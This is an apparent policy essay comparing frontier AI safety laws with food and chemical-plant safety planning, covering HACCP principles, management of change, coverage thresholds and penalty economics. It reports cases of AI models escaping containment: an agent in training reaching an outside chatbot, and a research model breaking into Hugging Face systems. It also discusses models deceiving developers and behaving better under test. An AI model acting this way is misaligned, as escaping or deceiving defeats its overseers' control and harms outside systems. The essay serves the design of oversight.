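EPA publishes less about its own general duty clause. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* reports 133 inspections and action at 73 facilities in the first three quarters of fiscal 2024, but these totals cover both the general duty clause and RMP. EPA can also order a site to act before an accident if it finds an imminent and substantial danger, but by 2002 it had used this power only once for a reactive hazard.

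A general duty for AI developers would face the same test, which would be harder to meet. The duty would work best against carelessness with a known remedy, such as leaving a dangerous model's parameters on a badly protected server. If a model might deceive its developer, the company's safety documents would probably show that it recognised the hazard, but a regulator would struggle to prove that death or serious harm was likely, or that a feasible fix existed.

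A duty like the one OSHA enforces might also lead AI developers to write down as little as possible, because OSHA can use a company's memos, safety rules and near-miss reports as evidence that it knew about a hazard. A planning duty partly avoids this problem, because failing to look for hazards is itself a violation.

The clauses' one real strength is that nobody has to update them. Richard Fairfax, a former head of enforcement at OSHA, told Safety+Health that no set of standards could cover every present and future hazard. OSHA's own flowchart allows 5 to 12.5 years to make a new rule, which is long enough for several generations of frontier AI models. A general duty therefore makes sense as a backstop, as long as nobody relies on it to make firms plan.

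### Whole sectors, with a way out

Food regulators mostly avoid lists of dangerous products. Under the Food and Drug Administration's seafood rule, every processor must analyse its hazards, but it must write a HACCP plan only if it finds a hazard that is reasonably likely to occur. About 30% of the plants that inspectors visited needed no plan. Those plants still had to do the analysis, but they didn't have to adopt controls for hazards they didn't have.

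A rule that applies to a sector must still define who is in it, and the seafood rule leaves out shops and restaurants. The more serious weakness is that each plant first decides for itself whether it has a hazard that requires a plan. If it finds none, it saves the cost of a plan, so it has a reason not to look very hard. An inspector can disagree, but only after visiting the plant and redoing some of the analysis.

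In its 2002 study, the Chemical Safety Board suggested a similar arrangement for reactive chemicals. Simple criteria, such as a site's industry code, accident history or number of employees, would determine which sites had to evaluate their hazards. If the evaluation showed that a catastrophe was possible, the regulation would cover the process. The Board thought this would allow a more comprehensive analysis than a list, but warned that both the firms and the regulator would need experts. OSHA kept its list. EPA maintained that the Clean Air Act required it to list substances individually, so it couldn't have switched without a change in the law.

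### Covering the developer instead of the model

For frontier AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to cover large developers as entities, regardless of which models they build. Their sample statutory text defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The research that counts is work on advanced models trained on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim that the models can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks.

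The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. They would also consider a test based on computing spending alone, or one combining spending with a compute threshold. California already uses a similar hybrid, which combines compute with revenue, but a spending test would also cover a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell.

One argument for entity-based laws is that they don't discourage testing. If a law applied only to models with some dangerous ability, a developer could avoid coverage by not testing for that ability. An entity-based law that uses a company's spending to decide coverage removes this incentive, because spending doesn't depend on test results.

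They also point out that many of the risks aren't properties of a single model. For example, a foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage a safety system. They also describe a developer with one model that is a very capable agent but lacks dangerous biological knowledge, and a weaker model that has the knowledge. The two together might be dangerous even though neither is especially dangerous alone. The chemical lists have a similar problem, since 36% of the Board's incidents happened when incompatible chemicals came into contact. A regulator who assesses items one at a time will tend to miss such dangers, whereas a developer that has to examine all of its activities at least has the chance to find them.

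Banking law offers a precedent, because American regulators supervise many financial firms as whole organizations. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast this with medicines, which regulators approve one at a time. A drug maker's later conduct doesn't usually make a drug already on sale more dangerous, but a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. AI services that developers run and modify every day seem closer to banking.

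Covering the entity also avoids the need to define a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their systems, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much change makes a model new. An entity-based law could instead require reports at fixed intervals, plus another whenever the developer makes a decision that is likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

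The proposal still relies on a fixed threshold of $1 billion, though it applies to companies instead of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to need less frequent revision than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models do. That is plausible, but the threshold could be in the wrong place to begin with. For example, a training run of 10^26 operations that used 20,000 chips for 145 days would cost about $174 million if each chip cost $2.50 an hour to rent. Salaries and failed experiments would add to the bill, but a lean company could cross California's compute threshold and still spend well under $1 billion.

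### Four difficult cases

If a company of 30 people spends $20 million on a model that turns out to be very good at designing pathogens, a $1 billion spending threshold would not cover the company. If the model only does biology, the sample wording would leave the company out however much it spent, because the model was not meant for a wide range of tasks.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those models. A separate entity-based regime might work if only a manageable number of firms developed them, though they doubt the number would stay manageable. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail anyway without international cooperation. They most firmly support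 investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which is sensible but doesn't regulate the firms developing these models. A general duty clause would at least apply to those firms.

Whether a distilled open-weight model is covered depends on who distils it. If a large developer distils its own big model, it is already covered, and its plan must address the small model however little compute that model took. This is a clear improvement on a compute threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, would almost certainly have fallen below the 10^26 threshold in an earlier California bill.

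Neither a spending test nor a compute threshold covers an unrelated start-up that distills a model, or someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. The law can still require a covered developer to consider these possibilities before it publishes the parameters, because no one's plan can do much after publication.

A developer that spends $1.2 billion a year could try to avoid the planning requirement by splitting into four companies that each spend $300 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law has long dealt with such tricks. Courts can sometimes look through a company to its owners, and banking regulators use tests of common control to treat related firms as one. California's law already counts affiliates' revenue. With so few firms near the frontier, a sham reorganisation would also be easy to spot.

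This answer seems right for companies under one owner. It is weaker for a laboratory that is legally independent but relies on a larger partner for money, chips and training data. A test of control might not treat the two as one, even though their joint project is well above the threshold. A chemical plant that cuts its stocks to get below a threshold at least reduces the amount that can leak, but a developer that moves its spending between companies makes nothing safer.

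As written, the sample definition covers foreign developers, including a Chinese company that spends enough. But American officials would have to establish the research budget of a firm whose accounts they may be unable to inspect, and $1 billion buys different amounts of research in different countries. A government can make planning a condition of selling in its market, as the EU does by applying its AI Act to foreign providers that place models there. That gives it little leverage over a developer that has no local business and posts its model online. Any other domestic trigger, including a compute threshold, would have the same weakness.

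### The cost of drawing the line in the wrong place

Coglianese and Crum list when to require a leash among the unsettled questions in management-based regulation, and offer rules of thumb instead of a threshold. A regulator might ask whether a human doing the same task would face regulation, or what is the worst that could happen because of the AI. They also suggest ordinary cost-benefit analysis, using the mistakes people already make as the baseline.

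These questions work reasonably well for a film recommender or a pizza delivery robot, but they help much less with a general-purpose model. Finding out the worst such a model could do is most of the work of a hazard analysis, so a regulator can't use the answer to decide which firms must do one.

Regulators can get around this by using a simple test to decide which firms are covered and accepting that it will often be wrong. How serious the mistakes are depends on what the test requires of the firms it covers. Let *p* be the chance that a firm has a serious hazard, *b* the harm that controls would prevent if it does, *k* the cost of the controls and *c* the cost of investigating.

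- If every covered firm must install the controls, covering a firm is worthwhile when *pb* > *k*, or *p* > *k*/*b*.
- If every covered firm must investigate, and install controls only if it finds the hazard, covering it is worthwhile when *p*(*b* − *k*) > *c*, or *p* > *c*/(*b* − *k*).

Suppose an investigation costs $1 million, controls cost $50 million, and controlling a real hazard prevents $1 billion in harm. A threshold that triggers controls is then worthwhile only for firms with at least a 5% chance of having the hazard. If the threshold triggers only an investigation, a chance of about 0.1% is enough, or about 0.2% if investigations find only half of the hazards. These numbers are invented, but the gap will be large whenever investigating is much cheaper than controlling.

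Under management-based regulation, lawmakers must still decide which firms to cover, but they can draw a cruder line and include more firms than would be tolerable if the line also fixed the controls. This is the approach's main advantage on coverage, and it only reduces the harm of covering firms unnecessarily. Missing a dangerous firm is as harmful as ever, which is a reason to draw the line broadly.

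This suggests regulating frontier AI in two stages. A lawmaker could require a short hazard analysis from any developer that passes a spending test or a fairly low compute threshold. The largest developers, and any developer whose analysis finds a serious hazard, would also have to write a full plan. An out-of-date threshold would then do less damage, because it would no longer determine which controls a model needs. But smaller developers, like the seafood plants, could avoid the full plan by reporting that they had found no serious hazard. The two-stage approach would therefore depend on the law requiring a thorough hazard analysis.

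## What the hazard analysis and plan must contain

To get a thorough hazard analysis from a firm, a law has to specify what the analysis involves. Food and chemical regulators have done this in detail, mostly without ranking dangers in advance. The American frontier AI laws leave out several steps those regulators require. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to their requirements.

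### The seven principles of HACCP

FSIS wrote the seven principles of HACCP into its meat rules in 1996. In a plant that makes roast beef, they work like this:

1. The plant analyses its hazards. It draws a flow chart from raw beef to finished product and asks what could go wrong at each step. A hazard belongs in the plan if a prudent plant would control it, either because it has happened before or because it reasonably might.
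2. The plant identifies its critical control points, the steps, such as cooking and cooling, where it can prevent a hazard, remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level.
3. It sets a critical limit for each control point. For cooking, the limit could be 112 minutes at 130°F. For cooling, it could be an hour and a half to get from 130°F down to 80°F.
4. It monitors those limits. The plan has to state what staff will measure and how often.
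5. It decides in advance what to do when a batch misses a limit. Staff have to remove the cause, bring the step back under control, prevent a repeat and keep unsafe beef off the market.
6. It verifies the plan. At the start this includes validation, which means showing that the limits really do control the hazard. Later it means calibrating thermometers, watching staff take readings and reviewing the results.
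7. It keeps records, including the hazard analysis, the evidence behind each limit and the readings, which staff must write down as they take them.

The FSIS rule lists ten possible sources of hazards, such as parasites, drug residues and natural toxins, as a starting point, but the plant must also look for hazards from other sources. If an unforeseen hazard arises, the plant must hold the affected product and have a trained person decide whether the plan should cover that hazard in future.

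A meat plant must also reassess its plan at least once a year and whenever a change could affect the hazard analysis. The rule's examples include new suppliers, a different recipe, higher production volume and new personnel.

### What chemical plants must write down

PSM, the workplace standard for sites with dangerous chemicals, has similar requirements but puts more emphasis on finding hazards. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the current text in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), requires a team to carry out a process hazard analysis. The team must include someone who knows the particular process and someone who knows the method of analysis, and it must consider past near-disasters, human error, the location of buildings, and what would happen if the safety controls failed. The employer must resolve the team's recommendations and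 update the analysis at least every five years.

The standard lets the employer choose among several methods. In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, the team takes one part of the process at a time, states what should happen there, and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For a pipe that should carry 100 litres of coolant a minute, the team would apply "no" to the flow and ask what could block the pipe, how hot the reactor would get, and whether an alarm would warn anyone. The team can do this without a list of accidents, but it needs an accurate description of how the process should work.

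The employer then writes operating procedures for start-up, normal running, temporary operations and shutdown, including when an emergency shutdown is required and who is responsible for it. The procedures also give the operating limits, the consequences of going outside them and the steps for getting back within them. The employer must certify every year that the procedures are current.

The employer must also audit its compliance at least every three years and document its response to each finding. PSM doesn't require an outside auditor, so a site can use its own staff.

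### Management of change

On 1 June 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The company had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, which failed. A more careful analysis of the original plant would not have helped, because the pipe wasn't part of it.

Management of change is the rule for such cases. EPA's version for RMP, which J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) reproduces, requires written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, and for changes to the site that affect a covered process. Before making a change, the firm has to settle five things:

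- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- what it does to the operating procedures
- how long it will last
- who must authorise it

PSM has the same core. The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts up, and update the safety information and procedures. For each change, the employer has to revisit only the part of the hazard analysis that the change affects, rather than redo the analysis for the whole plant.

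The only exception is a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as a replacement that "satisfies the design specification". Swapping a worn valve for an identical one qualifies, but using a valve made of a metal outside the specification doesn't, even if the engineer who chose it is sure it's better.

The rule can also apply when the equipment stays the same. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a note by the law firm Fisher Phillips, discusses a 2009 OSHA memorandum on organisational change. Mergers, staffing changes and budget revisions may need review if they affect the process.

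Under management of change, staff only have to compare what they are about to do with what the firm has already analysed, so nobody needs to classify the danger first. This would be very useful for AI, because a system can become more dangerous without anyone training a new model. A developer might give an existing model access to email, let it run ten times longer on each problem, or connect a thousand copies of it. It might also halve the team that reads the monitoring alerts. A compute threshold would not detect any of these changes, and a capability threshold would detect them only if someone thought to repeat the tests.

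The rule would need adapting for AI, because training changes a model's parameters at every step and a literal version would be triggered each time. The design specification would have to describe the conditions under which the developer judged the model safe, such as its tools, network access, users, running time and monitoring. A change that stayed within those conditions would count as a replacement in kind.

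This handles deliberate changes fairly well, but a model can also gain new abilities from an extra month of training, even if nobody changes how it is trained. That has no close parallel in a chemical plant, where running a reactor for longer doesn't normally give it new abilities. A developer would therefore need to test at set intervals as well as whenever it decides to change something. It would also judge for itself which changes are trivial, and it has an obvious interest in finding that they are.

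### The duties in the frontier AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have almost identical lists of what a plan must cover. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the developer approaches ten matters:

- using national, international and industry standards
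- setting and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- applying mitigations based on those assessments
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights (the trained parameters)
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
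- governing the company so that all of this happens
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The verb "describes" is weak, because on a literal reading a developer that rarely uses outside testers could satisfy the fifth item by saying so. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is slightly firmer, since it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten matters. New York can also add to the statute without new legislation, because it gave rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports.

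Illinois adds an outside audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states. The Senate's version of the bill (Illinois General Assembly) requires the auditor to have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and to assess the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance. Neither the framework nor the audit is due until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

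The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate those risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, from identifying risks to reporting serious incidents.

| Planning step | California and New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
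| Search for hazards | Three kinds of catastrophe | Same | Four named risks, plus a search for others |
| Choose control points | No explicit duty | Same | No explicit duty, but mitigations must cover the model's whole life |
| Set limits | Developer sets capability thresholds | Same | Developer sets risk tiers and criteria for accepting risk |
| Monitor | Regular summaries of internal-use assessments | Same | Monitoring after release as well as tests during development |
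| Correct failures | Describe the response to critical safety incidents | Same | Reduce an unacceptable risk, or restrict or withdraw the model |
| Verify | Describe the use of third parties | Yearly independent audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Keep records | Five years for redacted material | Also the full audit report, until five years after deployment ends | At least ten years for key documents |
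| Manage change | New report for a "substantially modified" model at deployment | Same | New assessment when a change undermines the earlier one |

The American laws have a serious gap in their requirements for correcting failures. A meat plant has to act when a batch misses its limit, before anyone eats the beef. The three states require developers to respond to a "critical safety incident", and most of the definition requires that someone has already died or been harmed. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that crosses a limit without deceiving or hurting anyone probably doesn't qualify. The developer's own framework might require action, but the statutes don't require the developer to plan for a missed limit.

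The laws also differ sharply on management of change. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" model, but it decides for itself what counts as substantial. It must review its framework every year, and it must send the state a summary of its internal-use assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These are useful prompts, but none requires the developer to consider the effect of a change before making it.

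The EU code does require this for changes to models on the market. A provider must update its report on a model if it has reason to think that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power when the model runs, new integrations, and near misses involving similar models. If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. The provider must also generally update the reports on its most capable models every six months, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* indicates that OpenAI has adopted that timetable. These requirements amount to management of change, though the code doesn't call them that, and they don't use a compute figure or a capability level.

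### Which hazards the plan must cover

Removing capability categories from the test of who must plan doesn't remove them from the plan. All three states limit the plan to "catastrophic risk", and they define it narrowly. It has to be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

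- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The list of conduct seems more limiting than the death and damage figures, which get most of the attention. The second item covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so on a plain reading it excludes an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs the model at every step, however many people die. A model that gives dangerously wrong medical advice to thousands of patients would also fall outside. So would one that persuades 60 people to harm themselves over a year, since those are separate incidents.

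The developer still has to work out how a catastrophe could happen through the three kinds of conduct, but SB 53 does not require it to look for other kinds of hazard. The legislature found that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but that is a statement of intent, not an obligation. A developer could comply fully without asking what else its model might do. West Fertilizer's analysis similarly covered ammonia but missed ammonium nitrate.

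The EU code also names risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also list other risks the model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They draw up this list using incidents, near misses and information about similar models, then decide which of the risks are systemic. A risk needs no minimum death toll to count as systemic, but under the AI Act it must be specific to the most capable models and able to spread widely.

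So the EU requires a firm to search for risks outside the list, but the three American states do not. It is uncertain how thoroughly firms will search. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how the company meets the California law and the EU code, covers the same four risks that the code names: cyber offence, weapons risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI may have searched and concluded that nothing else qualified, or it may have concentrated on the risks it was sure to be asked about.

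It is still sensible for a law to name some risks as a minimum. No frontier developer should be able to leave biological weapons out of its analysis, and well-known hazards still cause accidents, as they did with reactive chemicals. To get firms to look beyond the list, the law could require a recognised search method, as PSM does, and a record of the hazards the firm considered and rejected. An auditor could then tell whether a short list came from a real search or was copied from the statute.

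### Keeping a research model off the internet

OpenAI's recent changes to how it trains models show that HACCP's steps can be applied to an AI hazard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out the company's controls from training to release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes them in detail.

On 20 September, an AI agent being trained on an information-search task found a faulty setting in OpenAI's research network and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

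OpenAI doesn't call its response a HACCP plan, but each of the seven principles has a counterpart in it.

The hazard is that a model in training could damage systems outside the company. OpenAI thinks it can't yet rely on alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent this during research. In July, one of its research models escaped its isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

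The critical control point is the boundary between the research computers and the internet. Inside that boundary, a sandbox restricts what the model can access, and a virtual machine separates the model's work from the underlying computer.

The critical limit is no live internet access during frontier training.

For monitoring, OpenAI watches everything its frontier models produce in research. An alert that a model has reached the internet goes to security staff.

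The corrective action is to stop the job, which now happens automatically when monitoring detects internet access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this, so individual researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the system itself goes down. After the September incident, OpenAI also looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers, much as a meat plant must remove the cause of a problem and prevent it from recurring.

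To verify the boundary, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to get through it.

OpenAI investigates failed safeguards even when they caused no harm, and publishes cases where it considers publication possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if people disagree, an internal safety group decides. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

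The 35 seconds that have drawn attention are counted from the decision to stop. In September the slow part came before that decision, between the first alert and the end of the job, so automatic stopping probably matters more than the speed of the halt. A HAZOP team might also have found the weakness in advance by applying the guide words "other than" to the destination of the agent's searches, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

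The safety review between stages works like management of change. When staff start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI treats this as a large change in risk. Changes within a stage need the same attention. For example, OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and a hazard analysis written for a single agent wouldn't cover that.

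This plan is the most HACCP-like part of OpenAI's safety work, but most of it goes beyond what the law clearly requires. The processes in OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, apply to covered models deployed externally and, for the risk of a model circumventing oversight, "in some cases internally". The state laws define catastrophic risk to include risks from developing a model, but none of their ten items specifically mentions containing a model during training.

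### Where the comparison with food fails

A meat plant's critical limit rests on a measured kill rate. At a constant temperature, the share of *Salmonella* that survives after *t* minutes is roughly:

S(t) = 10^(−t/D)

Here *D* is the time it takes to kill 90% of the bacteria. At 130°F, *D* is about 17 minutes, so 112 minutes gives the required 6.5-log10 reduction. If the oven fails after 100 minutes, the plant can calculate that about one bacterium in 640,000 has survived instead of one in 3.2 million. That is five times the allowed number, and the plant can work out roughly how much more cooking is needed.

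Nobody can do that calculation for the 35-second halt. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay comes from the way the system temporarily stores permission checks, and OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero. OpenAI hasn't derived the figure from the harm a model could do in that time. How much the delay matters also depends on what is running. If 10,000 agents are running, they can do about 97 hours of extra work between them before they stop.

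A limit of no internet access avoids part of this problem, because the developer doesn't need to know how much access is dangerous. It still needs to show that the model has no access, and the September incident shows how hard that is. Testing is also harder than checking an oven for cold spots where *Salmonella* could survive, because a capable model may search for a gap.

The bigger difficulty comes when the model leaves the research network, because it then needs internet access to be useful. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment, on monitoring, and on classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. Before staff use a model, the company replays past sessions of its coding assistant to see how often the new model misbehaves. If a developer replayed 10,000 sessions and found no failures, it could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below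 about 3 in 10,000. At a million sessions a day, that would still allow up to 300 failures daily. The estimate also assumes that real use resembles the replayed sessions and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

Some AI limits can have a firmer basis because a developer can check the numbers behind them. For example, if a model's weights take up a terabyte and the network sends out at most one megabyte a second, copying them through that connection takes about eleven and a half days, although a thief might compress the file or find another route. Such limits control access, copying and time. The plan's purpose is closer to preventing disasters in use, and there is no comparable figure for how much deceptive behaviour in a test predicts one.

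An AI developer can therefore carry out all seven principles and still not have validated its plan in the HACCP sense. It can show that it set a limit, monitored models against it and responded when one crossed it, but it can only argue that staying within the limit makes a model safe.

### From a plan to a safety case

A safety case is one way to set out that argument. A plan lists what the firm will do, whereas in a safety case the firm makes a claim, such as "this training run won't cause serious harm outside the company", and has to show why the evidence supports it. Regulators of nuclear power and other dangerous industries already use safety cases.

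For the research network, the claim might depend on three others: that a model can't get through the boundary, that a second barrier will hold if the first one fails, and that staff or automatic systems will stop the model before it does much damage. The safety case has to show that the two barriers recorded in the plan won't fail together.

Two barriers can be much less reliable together if a single fault can disable both. Suppose, for illustration, that each barrier misses one escape attempt in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both miss only one attempt in 10,000. But if a faulty setting also disables both barriers once in every 1,000 attempts, the combined failure rate rises to about one in 900. The plan would look the same in both cases.

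OpenAI published its first guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, eight days after the September incident. They cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. The main addition is that OpenAI now believes structured safety documents should be required before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Previously the important documents mostly came at release, but the July and September incidents both happened before release.

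OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It is still working on a framework to codify the practice. For now, these are the company's own guidelines, which it can revise.

None of the three American laws requires a safety case. The EU code comes close, because providers' reports must include a detailed justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For a research network, one such condition might be that an agent can pass messages outside the network. The developer could check for this each time it added a tool or connected more agents, even if it did not know the model's capability category.

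## Why firms plan badly or ignore their plans

A developer can write a careful safety case and then ignore it, or write a careless one to avoid finding out that it has to do something expensive. Coglianese and Lazer model planning and acting as separate decisions, and a regulator may need to penalize both careless planning and failure to follow the plan.

### Two decisions and two penalties

In the model, a firm first decides whether to plan, which costs it *Cp*. If it plans, it learns *M*, its own net gain or loss from carrying out the plan. *M* is positive if a safer process also saves the firm money, and negative if the firm pays and only other people benefit. The firm doesn't know *M* in advance, so it bases its decision to plan on the expected value, *E(M)*. Once it knows *M*, it decides whether to carry out the plan.

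The regulator can influence both decisions through penalties. *P1* is the expected penalty for not planning, and *P2* is the expected penalty for planning and then not acting. Each is the fine multiplied by the chance that the firm will have to pay it. A firm that cares only about money will act on its plan if *M* > −*P2*. It will plan if *E(M)* − *Cp* > −*P1*.

The duties that a law needs depend on what the firm would do without any penalties:

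| | Acting on the plan pays (*M* > 0) | Acting on the plan costs the firm money (*M* < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Planning looks worthwhile (*E(M)* > *Cp*)** | No duty needed | Duty to act |
| **Planning looks like a waste (*E(M)* < *Cp*)** | Duty to plan | Duties to plan and to act |

A voluntary scheme may sometimes be enough. Many European firms adopted the European Commission's guidelines on environmental management though no law required it, since pollution can be a sign of waste. Coglianese and Lazer warn that some firms may join such schemes for the publicity and keep polluting.

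A duty to plan is enough when a firm would profit from changes it hasn't looked for. Massachusetts relies on this idea in its law on toxic chemicals, which requires firms to plan but not to act. A duty to act is needed when a firm finds that cutting pollution would cost it more than it saves, even though the public would benefit.

Coglianese and Lazer think most firms probably need both duties. A food plant has some reason to keep its products safe, but investigators have trouble tracing contaminated food to a particular plant, so the plant escapes much of the cost of its mistakes.

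Frontier AI developers seem to belong in different cells for different hazards. Preventing a coding agent from deleting a customer's files makes the agent easier to sell, so a developer will probably plan for that anyway. Withholding a profitable model because it might help someone make a pathogen mostly protects people other than the developer and its customers.

### How a duty to act can discourage planning

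Suppose a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it, and a 90% chance that it will reveal nothing useful. *E(M)* is then $100,000. If planning costs $50,000, the firm will plan even without a legal duty to do so.

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. *E(M)* becomes:

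0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

The firm would now rather not plan. Coglianese and Lazer use this example to show that enforcing plans can stop firms from making them. The firm expects to lose $150,000 by planning, including the $50,000 cost of planning itself, so *P1* has to be more than $150,000 to make planning the better choice. If the regulator catches one in ten firms that don't plan, the fine has to be more than $1.5 million.

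The example also takes for granted that the regulator can make the firm spend the $2 million. For that, *P2* has to be more than $2 million, which means a fine of more than $20 million at the same odds. With a smaller fine, the firm would rather risk the penalty:

| Fine for not acting | *P2* at one-in-ten odds | If the firm finds the $2 million measure | Expected gain from planning |
|---|---|---|---|
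| None | $0 | It ignores the measure | $50,000 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | It ignores the measure | $40,000 |
| $10 million | $1 million | It ignores the measure | −$50,000 |
| Just over $20 million | Just over $2 million | It carries out the measure | −$150,000 |

With a $1 million fine for inaction, the firm plans willingly and finds the measure but doesn't carry it out. This is paper compliance, in which a firm produces the required documents without changing its practice. With a $10 million fine, the firm still wouldn't carry out the measure, and it would also stop looking for it unless *P1* was high enough. So raising the penalty for inaction can make matters worse if the new penalty is still too low to make the firm act.

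Even when *P1* is high, a firm can avoid the penalty with a cheap plan that identifies no risks. Coglianese and Lazer expect some firms to treat planning as a "paper exercise" for this reason. *P1* therefore has to apply to shallow analysis as well as to missing documents, but shallow analysis is much harder for a regulator to prove.

### Fines and the cost of a delay

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek, according to the National Law Review. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while amending the bill. They also exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

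New York's amended RAISE Act allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can impose much larger fines on providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The smallest company that must write a plan under SB 53 has revenue of about $500 million a year, or $1.4 million a day. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which is about 18 hours of revenue for that company and less for larger ones.

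Suppose a larger developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, and finishing some safeguards would delay a new model by a month. If the developer loses 5% of that month's sales, the delay costs it about $83 million.

| Law | Maximum fine for one violation | Expected penalty at one-in-ten odds |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York RAISE Act | $3 million, if repeated | $300,000 |
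| EU AI Act | $600 million | $60 million |

The 5% is a guess, and some of those sales might be delayed rather than lost. The EU's expected penalty would outweigh the delay if the true loss were below 3.6% of a month's sales, so it is debatable whether the EU fine is big enough. The American fines are far too small to outweigh the delay. Even if California were certain to catch the developer, a court would have to find 83 separate violations for the fines to match the cost of the delay.

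SB 53 also sets the same $1 million penalty limit for failing to publish a framework and for failing to follow it. In the worked example, the fine for not acting had to be more than 13 times the fine for not planning. Writing a framework is fairly cheap, but a developer may have to give up a lot to follow it, so the limit is less likely to deter a developer from ignoring its framework than from failing to publish one.

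A government that can delay a release has a much stronger sanction than either state's fines. According to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Trump administration in effect limited how Anthropic could release its Mythos-class models in June 2026. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. A forced delay takes away roughly what the developer hoped to gain by skipping the safeguards, however large the company is. But a developer can plan to avoid a delay only if it knows what would cause one, and ARI complains that the administration has not specified its criteria.

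### Banks that assessed their own loans

A firm that must control any serious risk it finds can save money by finding less risk. Banks have had this opportunity for about two decades. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank safety, a bank must have enough capital (money from its shareholders that can absorb losses) to cover the risk of its loans. Banks generally prefer to hold less, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. Basel II, the second version of the rules, lets a bank use its own statistical models, with its supervisor's approval, to estimate how likely each borrower is to default. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needs.

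In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied German banks, which began using the new approach in 2007 and moved their loans over in stages. For a while, the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the older standard rules, so the economists could compare the two groups within each bank instead of comparing good banks with bad ones.

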